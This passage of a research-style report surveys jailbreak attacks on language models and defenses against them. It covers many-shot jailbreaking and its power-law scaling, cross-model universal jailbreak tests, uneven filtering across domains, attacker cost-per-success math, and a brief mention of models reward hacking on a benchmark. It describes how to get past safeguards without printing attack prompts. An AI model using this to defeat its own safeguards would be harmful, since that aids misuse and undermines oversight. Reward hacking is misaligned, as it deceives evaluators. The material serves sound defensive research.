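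Retraining the classifier on the generated examples was the strongest of five defenses. With just one successful prompt per strategy, it cut the average success rate by 99.6 percent for the known strategies and by 93.6 percent for the unseen variants. Regular expressions also worked very well against the strategies they were written for, with more than a 15-fold reduction from one example, but they did noticeably worse on variants. The rewording experiment exposed the same weakness in OpenAI's 2023 patch.

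Much of the drop in successful attacks came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on copies of the captured prompts, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12 percent of the time. With the full 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3 percent. Using a stronger model to write the examples helped less consistently, although going from the weakest to the strongest cut the remaining successes by about 40 percent.

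These results are strong evidence that one captured jailbreak can be enough to block most of its close variants. But the experiment was easier for the defender than real attacks would be. The researchers had fixed the variants in advance, and no attacker could probe the retrained classifier and adjust. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defense works might design around it. The variants were also modifications of strategies the defender had already seen, so the experiment did not test the defense against a wholly new one.

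A patient attacker could still succeed after a 93.6 percent reduction. A variant that used to work half the time would now work about 3 percent of the time, or roughly once in 30 tries if the attempts are independent. Whether this matters depends on whether the developer notices the failed attempts before one succeeds, which is why Peng and colleagues treat monitoring as part of the defense.

They also say the approach suits misuse in which each failure does little damage, or in which an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to respond. If a single answer could directly cause great harm, a quick patch after the fact is not enough.

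### Many-shot jailbreaking and the patch that only delays

Many-shot jailbreaking is harder to patch, because the attacker can respond by making the prompt longer. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five invented exchanges and worked consistently with 256. In one test, the success rate was still rising at about 70,000 tokens, the longest prompt tried.

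The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. If a user supplies a few English words with their French translations, the model can translate the next word without instructions. The same ability lets a model pick up a pattern of answering harmful questions.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law. If *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, then

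$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n)] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular harmful answer, so it falls as the attack gets stronger. *C* sets its starting level, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and *K* is the value it can't fall below. When *K* is zero, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α and height log *C* at one example.

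A patch could raise the line or flatten it, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose the model gives in once the left side drops to some level *L*. With *K* at zero, the attacker needs

$$n = (C/L)^{1/\alpha}$$

examples. If α were 0.5, a patch that doubled *C* would force the attacker to use four times as many. That is a real cost, and it might be prohibitive if the prompt no longer fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. But for any finite *C* there is still a number that works. Only bringing α close to zero, or raising the floor, would stop longer prompts from eventually succeeding.

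Ordinary safety training raised *C* and left α about the same. The researchers then trained models on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, rewarding harmless answers, and tested them on attacks with up to 30. They got the same pattern with two kinds of training. Anthropic wrote in its summary that this kind of patch "merely delayed the jailbreak."

The delay could also shrink, because combining many-shot jailbreaking with another known jailbreak lowered the number of examples needed, partly offsetting the gain from training. Meanwhile, developers enlarged context windows from around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. Larger models also tended to need fewer examples because they learn better from them.

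Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. When Anil and colleagues placed examples of refusals before a long attack, the attack's success rate fell only from 61 percent to 54 percent. Adding a written warning before and after the attack reduced the rate to 2 percent. This result was promising, but they had not yet measured how the warning affected answers to ordinary users.

### Later attempts to flatten the curve

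A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) made the earlier conclusion about training seem less certain. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks ending in an appropriate answer. They also tested input sanitization, in which the company hosting a model removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, which makes the fake conversation look less like a real one.

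This time training flattened the slope. For attacks meant to make the model insult the user, the slope went from clearly downward to roughly level, so adding examples no longer made the attacks more effective. At 48 examples, the longest length tested, attacks almost never succeeded against the trained model. Sanitization alone stopped the attack on three of the four test sets, and combining it with training worked best overall.

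The results may differ because the training attacks differed in length. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested on longer ones, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the type, and tested on up to 48. Ackerman and Panickssery may have taught their model to resist attacks of about the length it had already seen. It could take in only about 8,000 tokens, so they couldn't test much longer attacks directly. On one test set the slope still pointed downward, and they estimated that the jailbreak would return at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times what their model could read but would fit easily into many current models.

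The result is still encouraging because it shows that training can change how fast the attack improves, not just how effective it is at the start. But it comes from one small model and may not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger that learns faster from its prompt.

Researchers are still looking for defenses that take less effort. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed safety example, which would be quick to release because it needs no retraining or access to the model's parameters. The paper also describes the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking as unexplained, two years after developers learned of the attack and began to mitigate it.

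### Prompts, mechanisms and the limit set by over-refusal

By 2026, professional model testers assumed that a famous prompt would fail. Timm and colleagues collected attacks from papers, code repositories and forums but rarely copied them word for word, because "providers patch widely-circulated exact attacks." Instead, they rebuilt each attack around its underlying mechanism, and some of the rebuilt attacks worked on current models. They didn't test the original prompts for comparison, so their expectation that exact copies would do badly is based on experience rather than measurement. It is consistent with what happened to GPT-3.5 in 2023.

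The same tests show that a fix can work in only one subject. Expert testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, which included chemical weapons and cyberattacks, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. xAI had either patched biology specifically or made a change that happened to help only with biology.

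Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found a related imbalance in the three models they tested. They designed each attack to get past one kind of defense. On their measure that counts partial leaks, attacks that only disguised a prompt's wording scored 13 percent, while attacks aimed at the checks on the model's answers scored 72 to 79 percent. The researchers had to infer from the outside which defense each attack had beaten, so they may have matched some attacks to the wrong defense, but the gap is large. Developers appear to have become good at recognizing suspicious text but to be much weaker at recognizing attacks that the wording alone doesn't reveal.

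A patch therefore reliably stops exact copies of a known prompt. It can also stop most close variants if the developer trains the model on a wide range of generated examples. It doesn't stop attacks that use a mechanism the developer hasn't seen, and it may only delay an attack that grows stronger with length.

Developers could stop more variants by blocking more prompts, but they hold back because the model would also refuse harmless requests. Most of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected resembled ordinary prompts for games and stories, because both ask the model to play a character. Filtering the text of DAN inconveniences almost nobody, but filtering role-play in general would ruin a popular and mostly harmless use. Similarly, Anthropic notes that limiting the context window would entirely prevent many-shot jailbreaking, but this would also hurt users who want to give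 the model long documents.

Google may have patched Gemini Pro in February 2024 in a way that also blocked harmless requests. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) describes jailbreaks that worked on the model through its API on February 14. A week later, the public website refused some of them, along with some harmless requests to romanticize or beautify something. The researchers guessed that Google had noticed the problem and reacted. But they were comparing the API with the website, which may have been stricter all along.

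Patches differ in how they affect refusals of harmless requests. Ackerman and Panickssery's training reduced over-refusal on a test made of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier blocked ordinary questions only slightly more often than before. But their test was easy, because the people who compiled it had already filtered out inappropriate material, so few of the remaining questions would have been borderline.

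Patches harm legitimate users most near the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests. A classifier can learn to block a fake conversation with 200 harmful answers in it with little effect on ordinary users, because such a prompt has features they don't need. But a thief and the person who maintains a piece of software may ask for its flaws in exactly the same words. More training examples won't help a classifier tell those requests apart, so the developer has to choose which of the two to disappoint, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Account history and identity checks can supply some of the missing information about the user, but they don't make the jailbreak itself less effective.

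## Why a prompt that fails on one model works on another

Developers make that choice differently. They also differ in how much they spend on safeguards, which subjects they restrict most tightly and which services they offer their models through. A prompt that one company has blocked may therefore still work on another company's model, or on an older or cheaper version of the model where it was blocked.

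### The same attacks on four models

The most controlled comparison is FAR.AI's test of July 2026, which tried the same attacks on leading models from four companies. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks into 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance inside a piece of fiction. Another 21 support the request, 17 disguise the text or change its format, and 6 are fixed messages to send after the model's first answer.

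These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, so the researchers tested a sample. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice.

The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that would be dangerous to answer whatever the user's reason for asking, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

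Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that succeeded on at least half of those 24 were tested on all 72. Attacks that reached FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold on the full set in at least one domain counted as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks |
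|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Of the expert's 500 attacks, 77 percent were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none were on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. There were also none on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies' results are unlikely to be due to luck with one release.

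The gap between the models was much smaller without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent the 360 requests plainly, ten times each, Grok 4.5 gave a usable harmful answer to 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. The researchers also asked each model to label the requests as harmful or safe, and counted a refusal to label as "harmful." Grok 4.5 made one error and the other models made none. So Grok could identify harmful requests when they were stated plainly, but it still answered many of them when they were inside a jailbreak.

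Automated graders counted an attack as successful if the answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the specific harmful content. When checked against human judgments of 600 answers, the graders had wrongly passed 2.3 percent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than the table shows.

### Which techniques carried over

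Timm and colleagues compared how much each technique raised the success rate on Grok and Gemini. Three techniques helped consistently on both models, in almost every domain where any technique worked. Three others helped in some domains or on one model, but elsewhere they barely changed the success rate or even lowered it. A jailbreak copied from one model to another may therefore contain some parts that still help and some that don't.

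The expert used a few effective techniques and left out many that the random attacks included. The expert's attacks were also much more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the successful random attacks worked in only one. The expert had not tailored these attacks to any particular model.

Random and expert-built attacks nevertheless tended to succeed in the same places. Across the ten pairings of a weak model with a domain, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. The expert had become better at exploiting the weaknesses that random search also found, but hadn't discovered a different kind. Developers can therefore use a cheap automated test to find where an expert would get in.

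Techniques probably carry over because companies train their models on similar text in similar ways, which leaves similar gaps. The broadest example is the Italian study of verse, which covered 31 AI systems. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* (2025), a commentary by the security vendor F5, argues that models need to learn to recognize a dangerous idea and not just its usual wording. That fits the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, since safety training contains far fewer harmful poems than harmful questions. But getting past a system's controls is an easier test than FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold, so the poetry result doesn't show that verse is a universal jailbreak on all 31.

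### What the test left out

The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, because searching against a live model would have been too expensive to repeat for 1,500 attacks and 360 requests. Even their follow-up messages did not change with the model's answers.

This exclusion probably exaggerates the robustness of the strongest models most. The researchers note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after Davies reported that his team had broken every model it tried, but FAR.AI's result gives little reason to think either would withstand such a team.

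Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks also doesn't mean that none exists. By the usual statistical rule, that result is consistent with up to about three in 1,000 attacks working. In a space of 100 million combinations, there could be up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks, although an attacker would still have to find one.

The researchers tested ordinary chat requests sent through each company's API, the interface that software uses to reach a model. They didn't test models working as agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

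### How the order changes when attackers adapt

Cisco's security researchers tested part of what FAR.AI left out, comparing 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). They sent about 30,000 single prompts, then held more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker kept trying different approaches after a refusal.

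Single jailbreak prompts succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, with rates in the low single digits, but those rates rose to between 11 and 16 percent in conversation. The rate rose from a similarly low figure to nearly 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18 percent to 73 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The highest rate in conversation was 88 percent, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

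These models are older than most of those FAR.AI tested, and Cisco counted individual successes, not universal jailbreaks. The broad order is still similar, with Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and xAI. Adaptive attacks therefore don't seem to erase the differences between these companies, though they sometimes work even on the leaders' models.

Amazon's three models, however, resisted attacks better in conversation than in single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational attack success rate of all 15 models, about 8 percent, but its single-prompt rate was relatively high and would have ranked it much lower. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points.

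Cisco also sorted the conversations into five broad strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Within each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was large. So it's hard to estimate an attack's chance of success from its strategy without also knowing the target model.

Public rankings vary for similar reasons. In August 2026, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* placed Fable 5 first on F5's own leaderboard and Grok 4.5 last. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks the newer Grok 4.7 High third, just behind Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* lists Grok as the model family most susceptible to known jailbreaks over six months, and Haiku as the third most susceptible. These rankings use different attacks and group versions differently, so they don't establish which company is safest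 now, but they show the risk of judging a company by a model it has since replaced.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers a wider set of problems with 17 tests. One is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model acts against its own user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection. Attacks on it succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

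Google did well here and poorly in FAR.AI's test, but the two tests used different models and different kinds of attack, so the results don't conflict. The good result also may not reflect how Google's other models behave. On the tracker's test of reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task), Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

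### Unequal effort

The simplest reason a prompt fails on one model and works on another is that some companies have worked harder on safeguards. When Davies compared the latest models from several providers in late 2025, his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some and about five hours for others.

The best results in FAR.AI's test came from companies that had been building layered defenses for more than a year. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares four companies' protections against biological misuse. According to the essay, OpenAI and especially Anthropic have published a reasonable plan built around classifiers and decent evidence that it works, but neither company's case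 is complete.

Capability explains much less. Using results from the public competition his team ran with Gray Swan, Davies compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, so the real link could be somewhat stronger, but deliberate effort could still explain much of the variation.

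DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, attracted attention in early 2025 for its strong reasoning and then for how easily people could jailbreak it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) records later scores on a scale where 1 is best. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, R1 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 1.00. On HarmBench, a harder test, R1 scored 0.47 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. As in FAR.AI's test, the gap between models was much wider on more difficult requests.

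Closed American models can have the same problem as R1, which is open and Chinese. xAI's Grok-4, for example, scored 0.40 on HarmBench, lower than R1. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* found an even wider range among ten commercial models tested on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4 and 96 percent on a small model from the French company Mistral. Size may explain part of that gap, since the paper compared one company's flagship with another's budget model, but an attacker can use either.

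### Protection concentrated on biology

A company can also guard against misuse well in one subject and badly in others, as Davies found when he compared biology with other harmful material on a single model. FAR.AI's data shows a similar pattern at several companies. The researchers recorded how often each company's service rejected plain harmful requests before the model wrote anything. The table shows the average rates across their two sets of requests.

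| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies filter biology heavily. OpenAI also filters cyber heavily, and only Anthropic heavily filters everything on the list. With Gemini, a request outside biology almost always reaches the model, which then has to refuse it without help from a filter.

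The attack results fit this pattern. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain, so the large gap between companies almost disappeared in this subject.

The improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 was also confined to biology, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. xAI has continued to emphasize biology, reporting in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model on an outside firm's test of refusing disguised biological hazards while still doing routine biology. That may well be true, but the test doesn't measure how the model handles requests about explosives or hacking.

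Filtering before the model answers explains only part of the difference. OpenAI's service rejected 1 percent of plain chemical requests at that stage, yet no attack became a universal jailbreak for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the attacks. Grok's service rejected 39 percent of the same requests, but the model still had universal jailbreaks for chemistry. A company therefore can't judge its protection by how many plain requests it rejects.

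### What the model learned

Developers can also remove dangerous material before a model learns from it. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, gave companies lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their pretraining data. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that the lists were used directly in designing several frontier models. If the filtering works, a jailbreak may still get such a model to comply, but the answer will lack some of the knowledge the attacker wanted. The same prompt could produce a useful answer from a model whose developer did no filtering.

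Filtering harmful material out of training data works better for some subjects than others. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of an update to the International AI Safety Report, explains that filtering can reduce complex risks such as advice on weapons but does little about offensive text, because the datasets are too large to clean that thoroughly. Developers can look for the specialized information that complex weapons work requires, but a model can learn to insult people from almost any part of the web.

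Safety training differs too. Human raters score answers during some of this training, and their judgments vary and contain errors, so two companies with the same written rules could still produce models that refuse different requests. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks partly because of new training techniques, and that the improvement extends to longer tasks. Companies rarely publish enough detail for competitors to copy such training exactly.

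### Versions, settings and hosting services

A single model name can cover several products with different protections. Businesses often keep using an older version so that an update doesn't break their software, but they also keep that version's weaknesses, as happened with GPT-3.5 in 2023.

A newer version of a model may be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaced. CL Security Labs, a small group whose results have not had outside review, reports that its attacks succeeded 7.1 percent of the time on the original DeepSeek R1 and 16.7 percent of the time on the version released that May. The choice of prompts could explain part of the difference.

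A model's settings can matter even more than its version. When Cisco's researchers turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, which was off by default, the success rate of their conversational attacks fell from 88 percent to roughly half that. Help Net Security reports that the researchers found no mention of such an effect in any public benchmark or model documentation they reviewed.

Timm and colleagues ran their final tests at high reasoning levels because more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak and gives any monitor more text to check. Their results therefore show each model when it is close to its most resistant. An attacker who chooses a lower reasoning level may have an easier time than FAR.AI did.

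A prompt may fail on one service and work on another, even with the same model, because many outside filters belong to the service and not to the model. CL Security Labs tested a 405-billion-parameter open-weight model through the hosting company Together AI. None of its attacks succeeded on the shared service, but 26.6 percent succeeded on a rented dedicated server. The laboratory attributes the first result to the host's filtering, which made the model look safer than it was. This is a single example from an unreviewed source, but the mechanism is straightforward, and results from testing a model on one service may not hold on another.

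### Weights that nobody can recall

When a model's weights are open, the attacker completely controls the route to the model. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and Davies says he has seen much less progress on protecting them.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would be a stronger protection than a refusal, because an attacker would have nothing to unlock. But according to Help Net Security, people can often undo current removal methods with limited additional training. That training requires suitable material, which may be hard to find for the most dangerous subjects, so filtering could still slow down an amateur.

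When well-protected models wouldn't help with their work, FAR.AI's researchers turned to open-weight models, as their own theory predicts an attacker would. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests and write detailed reference answers for the graders. They also chose open-weight models to rate the drafts, because closed models frequently refused.

### Whether another model gives the same help

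FAR.AI's theory requires the other model to be about as useful to the attacker, and whether it is differs by subject.

For chemical weapons and explosives, FAR.AI's test supports the theory fairly well. Two leading hosted models, Grok and Gemini, had universal jailbreaks in these domains, and an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could expect to find one for a few hundred dollars or less. Someone whom Fable 5 refused could therefore have used one of those models instead. Some doubt remains because nobody checked whether their answers would work.

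The theory has less support in biology. Random search failed there on all four hosted models, so an attacker using basic methods would probably have failed on each of them. The attacker would then need better methods or an open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote detailed answers about biology for FAR.AI's graders, but experts reviewed the requests and not the answers. The exercise therefore shows that the model will comply, but not how much it knows.

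The International AI Safety Report's late 2025 update put the general performance of open-weight models less than a year behind that of the leading closed models. If the gap is the same for dangerous tasks, safeguards on a hosted model keep its most advanced abilities from attackers for less than a year. After that, an attacker can get similar help from an open-weight model, which nobody can patch. But an open-weight model could be close behind at programming and much further behind at virology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data.

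A delay of several months is more useful in some fields than in others. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If defenders use such a model first, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A nerve agent recipe can't be patched in this way and will be just as dangerous when open-weight models catch up. Governments could use the time to restrict ingredients or prepare medical supplies, but that is slower and less complete than updating software.

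Attackers' behavior so far is mixed evidence on whether they switch models when one refuses. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic caught used Claude even though less protected models were available. They may have wanted its greater ability enough to accept the extra work and the risk of detection. FAR.AI's assumption that refused attackers will move to another model is plausible, but its test measured models, not attackers' behavior. A capable group may stay with the best model, while an amateur who needs only ordinary malware uses any model that will write it.

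According to F5, by August 2026 open models were catching up with closed ones in capability, but the gap in security had stayed about the same. If both trends continue, attackers will lose less and less capability by switching to a model with weak safeguards.

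## Measuring the cost of a jailbreak in attempts, tokens and dollars

An attacker who can choose among several models will want to know what each one costs to break. That cost has two parts. The search cost, *F*, is what the attacker spends once to find a working jailbreak. The per-use cost, *v*, is the extra tokens, money and time that the jailbreak takes every time somebody uses it. Over *n* uses, the average cost of one use is

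$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

Suppose the search costs $278, which is FAR.AI's average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the jailbreak adds 70,000 tokens to each prompt, as the longest many-shot attacks did. *The Trojan Example* (2025) gives a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At that price, the extra tokens cost 17.5 cents per prompt. Newer models have different prices, and *v* changes in proportion to the price.

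An attacker who uses the jailbreak once pays $278.18. Over 1,000 uses, the average falls to about 45 cents, including 28 cents for the search. After about 1,600 uses, the attacker has spent more on the extra tokens than on the search. Most jailbreaks are much shorter than this one. A prompt of 934 tokens, the average for the longer family of DAN prompts, would add only about a quarter of a cent per use, so the search would account for nearly all the cost.

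If the finder posts a prompt and 999 other people use it once each, the average over all 1,000 uses is still 45 cents, but the finder has paid $278.18 and each of the others pays 17.5 cents. People who copy a published prompt therefore avoid any increase in the cost of finding it, but they still pay any increase in the cost of using it. If a patch forced many-shot attackers to use four times as many examples, each use would cost everyone 70 cents instead of 17.5, though that would deter few attackers.

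Patches also reduce *n*. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 50 uses, the average cost is $5.74, and anyone who wants to continue has to search again. The second search may be much cheaper than the first if a little rewording is enough, as it often was for GPT-3.5 in 2023.

### Cost per success

Failed attempts also cost money, but the attack success rate doesn't include that cost. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that this measure counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses up its whole budget.

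Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, correct for this by dividing the attacker's average budget per request by the success rate:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average budget per request}}{\text{attack success rate}}$$

If an attacker tries 100 requests, makes an average of 5 attempts at each and succeeds on 20, the total is 500 attempts, or 25 per success.

Miah and colleagues used this measure to test their own defense. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation and compares innocent and hostile interpretations of the user's aims. It then answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses.

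In one test, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each request. Against the original model, it succeeded on 90.8 percent of requests and used an average of 3.5 attempts per request, or about 3.9 per success. Against the defended model, it succeeded on 38.3 percent and used an average of 8.0 attempts per request, or about 21 per success. The success rate fell by a little more than half, while the number of attempts per success rose more than fivefold.

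Miah and colleagues call the ratio of defended to undefended cost the Defense Robustness Index. For seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns, it ranged from 3.1 to 122. The figure of 122 is very uncertain because the ICON attack, which produced it, succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7 percent). A third success would have lowered the index to about 81.

An attacker can also switch to an attack that the defense handles badly. NBF, a rival conversation filter, multiplied the cost of ICON by 31 but raised the cost of Chain-of-Attacks by only about 10 percent. The lowest index is therefore a better guide to a model's protection than the highest. But the seven indices can't be used to tell which attack has the lowest cost, because the budget is counted in turns for some attacks and in attempts or revisions for others. These units cancel in the ratio only when both costs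 come from the same attack.

The defense also uses tokens, even when the user is harmless. The defended model wrote an average of 251 tokens of reasoning per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack.

### Choosing a unit

Many researchers count queries, meaning calls to a model. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 9.5 queries per successful jailbreak for a method called X-Teaming and 35.3 for PAIR, an older method in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each reply. The paper's own method needed 7.9, but that count leaves out calls to the models that judged whether the answers were harmful. Queries also vary in size; one might contain 50 tokens and another 70,000.

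*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts arithmetic operations instead. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an attacker whose own 7-billion-parameter model processes 1,000 tokens uses about 14 trillion operations. This measure includes work that a query count can miss, such as testing 128 candidate prompts at every step of an attack. It also doesn't change when a company changes its prices. But it requires the target's parameter count, which companies often keep secret for their leading models.

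A cost in dollars is easier to interpret, provided it includes failed runs. *The Trojan Example* estimates $0.0185 for five rounds of its attack on GPT-4o and describes this as less than 2 cents per jailbreak, but this is the cost of one run, whether or not it succeeds. If 70 percent of runs succeeded, each success would cost 2.6 cents on average.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* combines success and effort in one score. An attack gets 1 for each success, minus a penalty of

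$$0.2 \times \left(\frac{\text{steps used}}{\text{steps allowed}}\right)^2$$

A successful attack scores 0.95 if it uses half the allowed steps and 0.8 if it uses all of them. This score can help researchers rank attacks, but it doesn't measure their cost, because a successful attack that takes 100 times as many steps as another scores at most a fifth lower.

Averages in any unit can hide a few requests that are much harder to jailbreak. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) counted the rounds that an adaptive attack needed before its first success. Among eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average ranged from 1.59 to 55.35 rounds, so size doesn't explain the difference. MiMo-7B-RL averaged 16.9 rounds, but its hardest request took 926. A tester who stopped after 100 rounds would have recorded the attack on that request as a failure. The base version of the model, without the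 later training, averaged 5.33 rounds.

### What repeated tries add up to

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 300. Each round of the attack in *The Trojan Example* cost about 0.37 cents, so 300 attempts at that price would cost about $1.10. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 is therefore cheap to break unless failed attempts have another consequence, such as a ban.

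Under these assumptions, the average number of attempts per success is 1/*p*, here 100, regardless of when the attacker gives up on a request. Giving up earlier reduces the average number of attempts per request and the success rate by the same proportion.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula overestimates success when it uses the average chance. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance per attempt on half of the requests and a 0.01 percent chance on the other half. The average is about 5 percent, and with that figure the formula predicts success on 99.4 percent of requests after 100 attempts each. The attacker would actually succeed on almost all of the easy requests and about 1 percent of the hard ones, or about half overall. Each failure is evidence that the request is hard, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

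The tests by Miah and colleagues show that the simple formula can still be adequate for short runs. In the ten-attempt test against the undefended Llama model, the attacker succeeded on 67.5 percent of requests within three attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on about 98 percent within ten, but the measured figure was 90.8 percent. In the same test on the defended Llama and two versions of another model, the results were within about 4 percentage points of the formula's predictions, some above and some below.

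Over thousands of attempts the differences between requests matter much more. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that makes many random variations of a refused prompt until one gets through, and reported that success followed a power law in the number of variations. Under such a law, the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to

$$N^{-\nu}$$

If the exponent ν is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the failures. If the tries were independent and had a fixed chance of success, failures would fall much faster, because each batch of the same size would cut the remaining failures by the same proportion.

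### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law isn't quite right either. His model comes from the physics of glasses, where a particle stays trapped until random motion carries it over a barrier. The chance that one variation of a harmful request gets a harmful answer is

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

with a maximum of 1. Here α measures how strongly the model resists the request in any wording. The second barrier, η, differs from one variation to the next. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Across requests, α follows a bell curve, and five numbers are enough to describe how both barriers vary for a given model.

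An attacker breaks the easy requests first, leaving the hard ones. Under Biroli's assumptions about how common very hard requests are, the exponent ν keeps growing slowly with the number of tries, so no single power law fits the whole curve. In his measurements, ν rose from about 0.1 at two variations to above 2 at several hundred.

Biroli fitted the model using up to 100 variations per request, then predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 variations on two small Qwen models. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. An earlier statistical model that assumes a fixed power law was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

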